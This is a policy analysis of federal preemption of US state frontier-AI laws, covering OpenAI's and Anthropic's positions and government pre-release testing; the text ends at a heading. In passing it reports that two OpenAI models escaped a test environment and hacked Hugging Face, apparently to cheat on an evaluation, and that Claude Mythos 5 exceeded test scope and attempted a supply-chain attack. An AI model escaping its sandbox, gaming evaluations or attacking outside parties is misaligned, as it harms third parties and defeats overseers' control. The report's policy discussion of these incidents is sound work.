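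The FTC published its policy statement as a proposal in July 2026, about four months late. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies lead customers to expect the most accurate answers the system can give. A company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal therefore deceives them, even if it does so to obey a state law. Federal law forbids deception, so a state law that requires it is impliedly preempted.

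The word "secretly" causes most of the difficulty. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by prominently telling users what its model aims to do, and a company that can obey both federal and state law by adding a notice has a weak claim that they conflict. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws at all. Noah Kenney, a consultant quoted in Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), called the effect "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". In any case, none of the three frontier laws requires a model to change a true answer.

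### Pressure on state legislatures

The order has had its clearest effects on state bills, although its text covers only existing state laws. White House officials used the policy behind the order to lobby state legislators, mainly in Republican states.

The White House sent a memo opposing a Utah bill on risks at leading AI companies while legislators were considering it. Melissa McKay, an advocate for the bill, told Axios that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). The Florida Senate passed an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but the House speaker refused to bring it up, saying he shared the White House's view.

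A Tennessee bill shows that the White House objected most to state regulation of frontier models. The bill, sponsored by Republican Senator Ken Yager, covered both frontier models and companion chatbots, which are products that imitate a friend or partner. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Yager promoted the whole bill at a hearing on March 24, then two weeks later backed an amendment that removed the frontier provisions but kept the chatbot rules. In Missouri, critics of an AI liability bill objected that the state could lose $900 million in broadband money, although the Commerce Department had not issued the conditions that might have caused the loss.

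Lobbying of this kind works only on legislators who care what the White House thinks. Illinois passed its frontier law, the strictest of the three, seven months after Trump signed the order. So far, the order has restrained Republican states that wanted frontier rules, but the Democratic states it was meant to restrain have kept theirs.

### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendation, a four-page outline. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes its seven areas, which include preemption, child protection, copyright, free speech and workforce training.

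States could keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, their zoning powers, and rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, unduly burden otherwise lawful uses of AI, or penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. The ban on regulating development would probably preempt most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, since their main duties concern how companies assess and manage risk while building models.

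The outline offers very little on catastrophic risk to replace the state frontier laws. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to evaluate advanced models, possibly in consultation with developers. That is the closest it comes to model access, and companies would not have to provide any. It would not require developers to publish a safety framework, and it recommends against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Developers would get relief from the state laws without having to give anything in return.

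Tech companies and venture capitalists praised the proposal, while legislators in states with strong AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). The proposal acknowledged that preemption needed an act of Congress, and the White House later discussed the subject with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

### The case for one national standard

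Supporters of preemption have better arguments than their record in Congress suggests. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, gave a House subcommittee a full version of them in September 2025 (Frazier 2025, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*). He argued that developers train one frontier model and offer it everywhere because a training run can last for months and costs a great deal. If California demanded one kind of training and New York another, no developer could afford a separate run for each state. The model everyone got would reflect the demands of the states with the most leverage, and people in Delaware would live with choices made by legislators they cannot vote out.

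Frazier concludes that Congress should regulate the development of frontier models and states should regulate their use. States could still police deceptive practices and require disclosures in particular settings. But defense against AI-assisted biological weapons, for example, is the federal government's job. Frazier also stresses that delay would hurt both Americans who would benefit from better AI and the country's position against China.

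Trump's order adds that a patchwork of rules is hardest on start-ups, which don't have billions in revenue to absorb legal costs. Haykel opposed the moratorium but accepts that a single standard could spare small firms high compliance costs and make the law clearer for businesses and consumers.

These arguments include almost no figures for what differing state laws cost, and the executive order gives none. Frazier cites research on the price of training frontier models, which shows why 50 training runs would be impossible but doesn't measure the cost of complying with SB 53. Frazier also cites a study of how the European Union's privacy law affected new apps. That law set largely uniform rules across the bloc, so the study is evidence that regulation can be costly, but not that differences between laws add to the cost.

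When he signed the order, Trump said that companies could not operate if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". The three frontier laws require no such approvals, and they are similar enough that a developer can comply with all of them using one model and one safety framework. Duplicate filings and the Illinois audit would still cost something, but probably not much for a developer large enough to be subject to those requirements.

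The prediction could still come true. If one state required developers to remove a capability from their models and another penalized them for doing so, Frazier's argument would apply in full. Congress might reasonably want to act before then, because companies and state agencies would otherwise build their practices around the conflicting rules. But this is a reason to preempt laws that dictate how companies train models, which the state frontier laws don't do.

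The revenue threshold also greatly weakens the argument that the frontier laws burden start-ups. A start-up that builds on someone else's model usually has no duties under them. Differing rules on the *use* of AI are a more plausible burden. A small company with no compliance department that sells résumé-screening software in 20 states may have to follow several hiring laws with different notices and definitions.

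MultiState, as cited by S&P Global, counted 145 state AI laws enacted in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, though counts depend on how an AI law is defined. At most two of these, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were laws for frontier model developers.

A few other statutes, including Colorado's original act, put duties on developers as well as on the businesses that use their systems. But many of the enacted laws Haykel examined regulate parties other than developers, such as Illinois employers, companies whose chatbots interact with Utah consumers, or New Hampshire state agencies. When the Senate voted on the moratorium, no governor had signed a law regulating frontier models. Haykel's examples were a California bill that Newsom had vetoed and a New York bill that was still pending.

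The best justification for the moratorium, the argument about training runs, supports preempting a handful of laws on AI development, some of which did not exist yet. But the moratorium would mostly have voided laws on AI use, which Frazier thinks belong to the states.

**Effects beyond a state's borders.** Frazier's concern about one state ruling the others is also the first legal ground the order gives the task force. Courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

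The Supreme Court narrowed one version of the argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement. Californians get nearly all their pork from other states, so the ban mainly affected farmers elsewhere. Without accusing California of favoring its own farmers, the producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule.

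Challengers can still ask a court to strike down a state law because it discriminates against businesses from other states. They can also argue that the law's burden on interstate commerce far outweighs its benefit to the state, because six justices kept an older balancing test in some form. The pork producers lost on that test too, but only by 5–4, and the five justices in the majority disagreed about why.

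Neither argument looks strong against SB 53. California treats local and outside developers alike, and several of the largest are based there. The law's burden is mostly paperwork, while its claimed benefit is a lower chance of mass casualties. New York's law affects mostly outside companies, and Representatives Evans and Langworthy said in a letter quoted by S&P Global that it made the state a "de facto national regulator". *Ross* suggests that this alone does not make a law unconstitutional.

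Frazier thinks AI is different because "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained to satisfy one state's law differs from a model trained to satisfy another's. The distinction is fair, and a court might accept it in a challenge to a law that dictated how to train models. But Frazier also claims that states lack authority over frontier models even when Congress has not acted, and existing case law does not support that. The argument works better as a reason for Congress to legislate, since the dormant Commerce Clause limits only the states. The Justice Department may also doubt the Commerce Clause argument, since its announcement on Colorado led with equal protection.

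Supporters of preemption have not shown that state laws are slowing American developers enough for China to overtake them, which would be a serious harm. When Trump signed the December 2025 order, he said of the race with China that "right now, we're winning by a lot", even though states had passed AI laws at a record pace that year. Many of those laws had not yet taken effect, so the American lead doesn't prove that they are harmless. The claim that state laws would let China overtake the United States was a forecast, and it applies much better to heavy rules on training than to disclosure rules.

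The best reason to prefer federal rules for frontier models is national security, because a federal agency, unlike a state emergency office, can assess classified threats from biological weapons. But this argument assumes that there will be federal rules, and the moratorium did not include any.

### Why the opposition crossed party lines

Democrats mostly objected that preemption would leave a regulatory gap. Reed complained that Congress was unable to legislate, and Cantwell's memo covered both the threat to broadband money and the loss of state consumer protection.

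Some Republicans opposed preemption for their own reasons. Republican legislators had sponsored some of the laws at risk, including the Texas privacy law and Utah's AI disclosure law. Governors disliked losing authority to Washington. In March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that state-led efforts were "fully consistent with conservative principles" and objected to officials pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to drop their bills. Populists distrusted the companies that stood to gain, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called the policy "AI Amnesty".

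The broadband threat made this worse, because rural states that vote Republican need the money too. Republican Senator Susan Collins of Maine helped lead the September letter asking for the guidance, and about 160 state legislators from both parties had asked Commerce to release the remaining funds, according to Telecompetitor.

These groups would not agree on what a federal AI law should contain, and some would oppose any preemption at all. But many state officials want Congress to act. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately create a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Their request is close to the opposite of a moratorium, and it suggests that some of the resistance to preemption might soften if it came with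 federal rules the states considered adequate.

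## OpenAI's offer of model access in return for relief from state rules

Two months before the House passed its moratorium, OpenAI proposed preemption as an exchange, in which companies that volunteered their models for federal review would get relief from state rules on frontier AI. In August 2025 it asked California to grant the relief itself, and by June 2026 it wanted Congress to make federal testing compulsory.

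### The March 2025 offer

In early 2025 the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI Action Plan. On March 13, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs submitted 15 pages of proposals, with preemption at the top (Lehane, 2025). The proposals described a "voluntary partnership" in which the government would get "learnings and access, where appropriate" and companies would get relief from the 781 AI bills state legislators had introduced so far that year.

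The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. A company that joined would deal with one federal office, and the government could test the company's models at secure federal sites. The company would get an easier path to government contracts, protection for the information it shared, and classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese espionage. It would also get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

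In a Bloomberg interview carried by Insurance Journal, Lehane said that part of the reward for volunteering for federal review should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". Lehane added that state oversight would be nowhere near as good as federal review.

The offer was vague about how much state law it would preempt. Many of the 781 state bills covered issues such as deepfakes and bias, but the preemption clause mentioned only frontier model security. Lehane's example was SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have barred developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the California State Assembly analysis. No state had a frontier model law in force yet, so the offer would mainly have protected companies from laws that states might pass later.

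The proposal was equally vague about the federal government's access to models. Lehane didn't specify which version of a model the government would see, for how long, or whether it would have access before release. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, told The Verge Today (2025) that the proposal "confuses me a little bit". The Verge Today also pointed out that OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the state laws.

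### Would companies volunteer anyway?

The best defense of the offer is that testing burdens a company and exposes it to risk. Its engineers have to support the testers, a launch may be delayed, and a version without safeguards might leak. A bad result could also come up in a lawsuit. A company that gets nothing in return may decline to take part, particularly if its competitors also decline.

Lehane added that state rules could give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. The Bloomberg Government commentary *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) defended the request on similar grounds, citing national security and economic dominance as well as federalism.

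When OpenAI offered model access in exchange for preemption in March 2025, it was already providing some of that access voluntarily. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had made models available for pre-deployment testing since 2024, and that many other leading labs did the same in May 2026. None of them got preemption for it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody would take part without relief from state law, but a weaker reply to the claim that companies would give more with it. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* observes that companies without binding commitments can choose when to participate in the voluntary testing program that President Trump ordered in June 2026. An analysis on Mondaq suggests that this choice may be constrained, since a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer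 national security scrutiny. The government therefore has ways to get access without preemption, but they depend on how much companies fear the administration in office.

Nobody knows whether relief from state law would get the government deeper access, such as months with a helpful-only model, because nobody has tried that exact trade. Lehane's other incentives (contracts, confidentiality and threat intelligence) might also be enough on their own. They would take nothing away from the states, and the submission doesn't explain why they would be too weak without relief from state law.

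### Access that a company can take back

If Congress had preempted state frontier AI laws in 2025 in return for promises of model access, a company could have made CAISI's tests nearly useless without quitting the program. It could have given CAISI a month with its next model but only three days with the one after that, or allowed access only with the safeguards switched on. The states still couldn't have regulated frontier models until Congress passed another law, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

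Congress could make this exchange much fairer by giving relief only to companies that keep participating. OpenAI's wording allows for this, since it describes liability protections for "participating companies". A company that withdrew would be subject to state law again, so companies would have a reason to stay.

The statute would have to define participation. If it set no minimum depth or length of testing, a company could keep its exemption by sharing very little. States might also have trouble resuming oversight at short notice, because a state office with no companies to supervise is easy to cut from a budget.

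Relief for every developer would be a weaker incentive, because a company that refused all testing would get the same exemption as one that gave CAISI everything it asked for. Lehane's promise of relief for "the private sector" could also mean every developer, although the interview suggests that OpenAI meant only participating companies.

Even relief limited to participating companies would appeal most to developers that find state law a burden. SB 53 probably places little burden on xAI, whose safety framework is thin, so an exemption would give it little reason to open its models to the government. Tougher state laws would make the offer more attractive. In effect, the federal government would be trading away the states' power to regulate in return for access, without the states having a say.

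States would get little in return. The submission gave them no role in the testing and no right to see the results. Their residents would benefit if federal testers caught a danger that no state could have found, which is a real possibility where the evidence is classified. But if CAISI lost interest or funding, a state attorney general could do nothing about it.

### The letter to Governor Newsom

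OpenAI's next version avoided the problem of consent by asking California to limit its own law. While SB 53 was pending, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed a safe harbor that would treat a frontier developer as complying with the state's requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. The state could have repealed the safe harbor later.

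The condition was easy to meet. Under the letter's terms, a developer had to sign an agreement, but its models did not have to do well in the resulting tests. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI, so it would apparently have qualified without doing anything new.

Lehane argued that states can't do the most advanced safety testing, which requires sensitive information and national security expertise. This is right, but SB 53 asked companies for disclosures and did not ask California to test models. A testing agreement with CAISI doesn't have to include those disclosures, so a company could have replaced its public duties with private tests. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and warned that some of the roughly 1,000 state bills then pending could slow innovation without making anyone safer.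 *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds), a critical essay, called the request regulatory arbitrage, meaning an attempt to choose the least demanding regulator.

California adopted only a narrow clause on equivalent federal incident reporting. The idea got further in Senator Cunningham's Illinois liability bill, which would have accepted either a federal agreement or a commitment to the European rules. Developers would still have had to write a safety protocol, according to the text on the Illinois General Assembly site. The bill's liability shield covered critical harms, meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people or more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm from biological and nuclear weapons. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill was still in committee on May 22, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

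### The June 2026 blueprint

By June 2026, OpenAI was asking for something quite different. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism," in which states work out a common set of rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country.

Most of the federal duties would come from the three state frontier laws, including the yearly audit that Illinois requires. Developers would also have to secure the weights of unreleased models. Organizations certified by CAISI would periodically conduct technical assessments of the most capable developers, partly to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

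Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend mitigations but could not stop a release. The developer would decide what to do and publish both the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

With this framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws aimed at "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on issues such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. Preemption would override the California, New York and Illinois laws that OpenAI recommends as the foundation for the federal law.

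Compulsory testing undercuts the original argument for preemption, because Congress doesn't need to reward companies for submitting models when the law requires it. Preemption then has to be justified by the case for uniform rules, and OpenAI does defend it as a source of "regulatory certainty". Compulsory testing also removes much of the imbalance in the 2025 offer, because a company could no longer withdraw from testing, and only Congress could end the testing requirement or preemption.

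State laws could end before the federal system works. This is the main worry in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line markup for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title. Congress can preempt state law on the day it passes a statute, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement, which nobody has an agreed way to measure.

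OpenAI says preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean either that the framework is operating or only that Congress has enacted it. Congress could settle this by delaying preemption until CAISI was evaluating models, but the blueprint does not include that condition.

Khan also thinks the deadline rule is flawed because it constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest. An underfunded CAISI would let models through by default. Khan would prefer a fixed extension to automatic permission. OpenAI's rule would stop a slow or hostile agency from holding up a release indefinitely, and Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of the process is a legitimate aim. A short extension would preserve most of that protection.

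The blueprint does not define some of its key terms. Khan expects years of litigation over the phrase "the same frontier safety risks" unless Congress writes a more precise one. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

A gap in the blueprint's incident-reporting duty appeared within weeks. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Because OpenAI had not released the models, the duty to report incidents "involving deployed models" might not have covered one of the most serious incidents of the year.

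OpenAI responded by asking California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity while models are still in training or testing, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. If Congress had already enacted the June blueprint, California would have had no frontier law to strengthen, and OpenAI would have had to ask Congress instead.

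### A model that does badly in a federal test

Suppose a large developer gives CAISI a new model three weeks before launch. The model refuses most dangerous requests, but the testers get around its safeguards and obtain expert-level help with a biological weapon. CAISI tells the company that the safeguards are inadequate. The company disagrees and wants to launch on schedule.

Under OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, a company could launch a model even if federal testing found it dangerous. The proposal set no pass mark and did not require the company to publish the result or fix the problem. Because the company had participated, it would apparently keep its exemption from state frontier rules. If the model later helped someone carry out an attack, the promised liability protections might also limit the victims' lawsuits, depending on how Congress wrote them. Federal officials would know about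 the danger and could press the company in private, but if they pressed too hard, the company could decline to volunteer its next model.

Under the blueprint, the company could also launch, but it would have to publish what CAISI found and how the company responded. Customers and reporters could then ask why it had gone ahead. OpenAI also says developers should stay liable for severe harms. Khan objects that a company could still release a model after disclosing the findings, and that holding it liable wouldn't undo a catastrophe.

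The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. This model has undergone one, so the rule as OpenAI words it would not stop agencies from using the model, even with a bad result. If CAISI had run out of time before finding the weakness, the company could have launched the model with no finding to disclose.

Under state law alone, CAISI's result has no automatic effect. SB 53 requires the company to summarize its own assessments of catastrophic risk and describe outside evaluators' role in them. The company might argue that this doesn't require it to publish CAISI's conclusions, and it could withhold details on national security grounds.

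The attorney general's best case would rest on the company's own safety framework. If the company had promised not to release a model with this capability until its safeguards held up in testing, launching would break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A vague promise would be much harder to enforce. From 2028 the Illinois audit could also reveal a breach, and Greenberg Traurig notes that the state's attorney general receives a redacted version of the audit report. Any enforcement or audit finding would probably come after the launch.

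On paper, the blueprint does the most here because it keeps the framework duty and adds publication of the federal result. But that would happen only once CAISI is ready, whereas California's law is already in force. The 2025 offer does by far the least.

### What the developers want now

Other organizations besides OpenAI asked for preemption in 2025. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reported that Google wanted it too. Just Security compared submissions to the White House from companies and other groups and found that preemption was a common theme.

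Anthropic has been more reluctant than OpenAI to support preemption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but accepted that a national transparency standard could eventually displace them, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In June 2026, the company told Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

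Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) defines that condition strictly. The federal law would have to match or exceed the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Congress should displace state law only for the functions it had expressly taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and courts should resolve doubts in the states' favor. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise calls for "surgical" preemption. A company that complied with the federal rules would get no immunity or safe harbor from state lawsuits, which rules out the central reward in OpenAI's 2025 offer.

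The companies also disagree about what the government should be able to do after a bad test result. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block or deter the release of very dangerous models, and it gives Congress several options. If an independent evaluation found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards, an agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict access to the model.

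Anthropic suggests that Congress might let the agency act only through the courts, and only on the findings of the company or the independent evaluator, not on the agency's own judgment of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it could also leave them waiting for a private evaluator to confirm a danger they already knew about. In the example above, CAISI's warning might not be enough by itself.

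OpenAI and Anthropic could both gain from strict federal rules. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals for California might protect it from smaller competitors that can't afford the same safeguards. He also said the safeguards might be necessary. Anthropic's proposals could protect it in the same way, although its framework covers only developers with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual research spending.

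OpenAI's public position became more supportive of state regulation during 2026, with some reservations. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, encouraged states to copy one another's laws and create a "de facto national standard", but told them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. By September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessors, and urged states to keep raising their standards until Congress acted. Lehane also called for mandatory national rules and did not mention preemption.

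OpenAI has not clearly given up on preemption. The September statement still recommends the June blueprint to Congress, including its call for preemption. That same month, Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums) that was campaigning to override state AI laws.

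## Government testing of frontier models under voluntary agreements

Companies have let the federal government test their models since 2024 without getting relief from state law, so there is already some evidence of what that access is worth. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in November 2026, so most of the published detail comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a private nonprofit.

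### The agreements with developers

In August 2024, under President Biden, the office that became CAISI announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has also renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

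NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements in general terms. CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a task force of national security experts. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use knowledge of weapons and hacking that they couldn't share with a company.

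The announcement doesn't specify how deep the access goes. It gives no minimum number of days, and the word "frequently" suggests that developers sometimes leave the safeguards on. It mentions neither model weights nor internal records. It also doesn't explain what CAISI may publish or whether a company can object.

By that May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. The government learns about dangerous capabilities early, and the companies get expert testing and a single federal office to deal with. States give up nothing, but the announcement includes no offer to share the results with them.

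### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that created a second route to access. It directs the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, the military agency that breaks codes and protects classified networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't use the 10^26 threshold, so it may cover different models than the state laws do.

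A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together and which are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure. Since the 30 days come before the partners' early access, the government could have the model well over a month before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so giving the government access for one day would also satisfy the order's wording.

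The head start is mainly for defense. If a new model can find unknown flaws in software that hospitals use, early access lets the government and its partners find those flaws and have the software's makers fix them before criminals have an equally good tool. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate this scanning and patching. It also calls for helping state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This help is one of the few direct benefits that federal access offers the states, and they did not have to give up any laws for it.

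Thirty days was a compromise. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, which Trump did not sign, would have allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. A White House spokeswoman defended the signed version as a "common-sense approach" that balanced innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty calendar days is about 21 business days, close to the 20 deemed appropriate for most evaluations under the European code of practice.

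By its own terms, the order also does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the program "voluntary in form" but stresses how much permanent machinery it builds. It also describes the program as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, which overlooks CAISI's 40 evaluations. The order does not put CAISI in charge of the new program, although CAISI has the most experience testing these models. It requires the three lead agencies only to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and BGR notes that the earlier draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultation altogether.

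| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director decides which models count |
| Risks tested | National security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Timing | Before and after release, with no stated minimum | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
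| Safeguards | Often reduced or removed | Not specified |
| Confidentiality | Allows classified testing; announcement gives no publication terms | Access subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property protections |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| State laws displaced | None | None |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The NSA writes the test with the Treasury and CISA, so it does not fully control the standard. But the test is classified, and a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no independent body to appeal to.

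The federation suggests bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so NIST would publish some. An extra reviewer would take time out of an already short window, which the federation accepts as manageable.

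### A framework that only companies have seen

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, an official said it was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

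Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, reviewed the framework at the White House on August 4. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the representatives were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been quite final. Officials confirmed that only the companies present would learn the details.

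They also told the companies that the voluntary tests would leave out open-weight models for now. Anyone can download such a model's weights, and the developer cannot recall them, so finding a dangerous capability before release would matter more for these models than for ones a company can switch off.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House shortly before the meeting to ask what standards it was using to evaluate models, and called for a transparent framework in law. The White House had not published its framework by September 10, CBS News reported, and it does not appear to have done so since.

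There are good reasons to keep some details of the testing secret. If the government published its hacking test, developers could train their models to pass it, and attackers might learn where to look for weaknesses. The reasons for withholding how many days the testers get or what happens after a bad result are less clear. Members of Congress who are considering preemption in return for more access need to know how much access the government already has.

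### From handover to report

NIST's announcement does not describe the steps of a CAISI evaluation. METR (2026) has published an outline of its own pre-release assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research.

Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the controls on it, and made an employee available for an interview. It also gave METR API access to the model for 10 business days, with the model's written reasoning visible. METR ran a few tests in that time, including an open-ended research project that the model carried out and wrote up, and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

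METR then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final version, and Anthropic included it in the system card, the document it publishes with a new model. Anthropic did not pay for the work.

METR calls this assessment preliminary and treats its own tests as a supplement to what Anthropic told it. An evaluator with two weeks can't rerun 212 benchmarks, so it has to trust most of the company's numbers. CAISI may be in a better position, since it can test in classified settings and developers often give it models with the safeguards removed. But a short deadline would make any evaluator rely more on the company's information.

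AISI's July 2026 test of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, shows what hands-on testing involves. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the evaluators gave the model a "capture the flag" challenge, in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The usual safeguards against hacking were off. The evaluators left internet access on, which was AISI's normal practice at the time, and ran the test 43 times.

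In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets unrelated to the test. AISI published an incident report on August 4 and no longer enables internet access by default.

Nine in 43 is about 21%. If each run independently had that chance of going wrong, an evaluator with time for only five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing unusual. With 43 runs, seeing nothing unusual would have been very unlikely.

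### What testing has given the public

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the best evidence that government testing makes models safer. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways to get past a model's safety rules. The British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time AISI's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

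AISI passes its findings to developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Some of the 40-fold improvement may be due to this testing. It is unclear how much, because companies also have their own reasons to make their models harder to misuse, and there is no comparison group of similar models that the institute didn't test. Even after the improvement, the several hours needed to get past the safeguards is not long for a determined attacker.

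CAISI's testing may have done as much good. It works with the same kind of access, and NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of its agreements. But NIST announced the number of evaluations without their findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems were performing.

An Associated Press story carried by ABC News compares CAISI's testing with car safety. The federal highway safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. A hospital choosing an AI model can't look up CAISI's evaluations the way a family can look up a car's crash-test results, and no federal standard requires the model to reach any particular result.

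The main public benefit of CAISI's access is therefore indirect. Companies may fix problems before release, and officials may prepare for capabilities that are about to spread. These benefits could be large, particularly for biological weapons, where publishing the details would be dangerous. But voters and state legislators, who would give something up under a preemption deal, have to take these benefits mostly on trust.

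### What a company's unpublished records add

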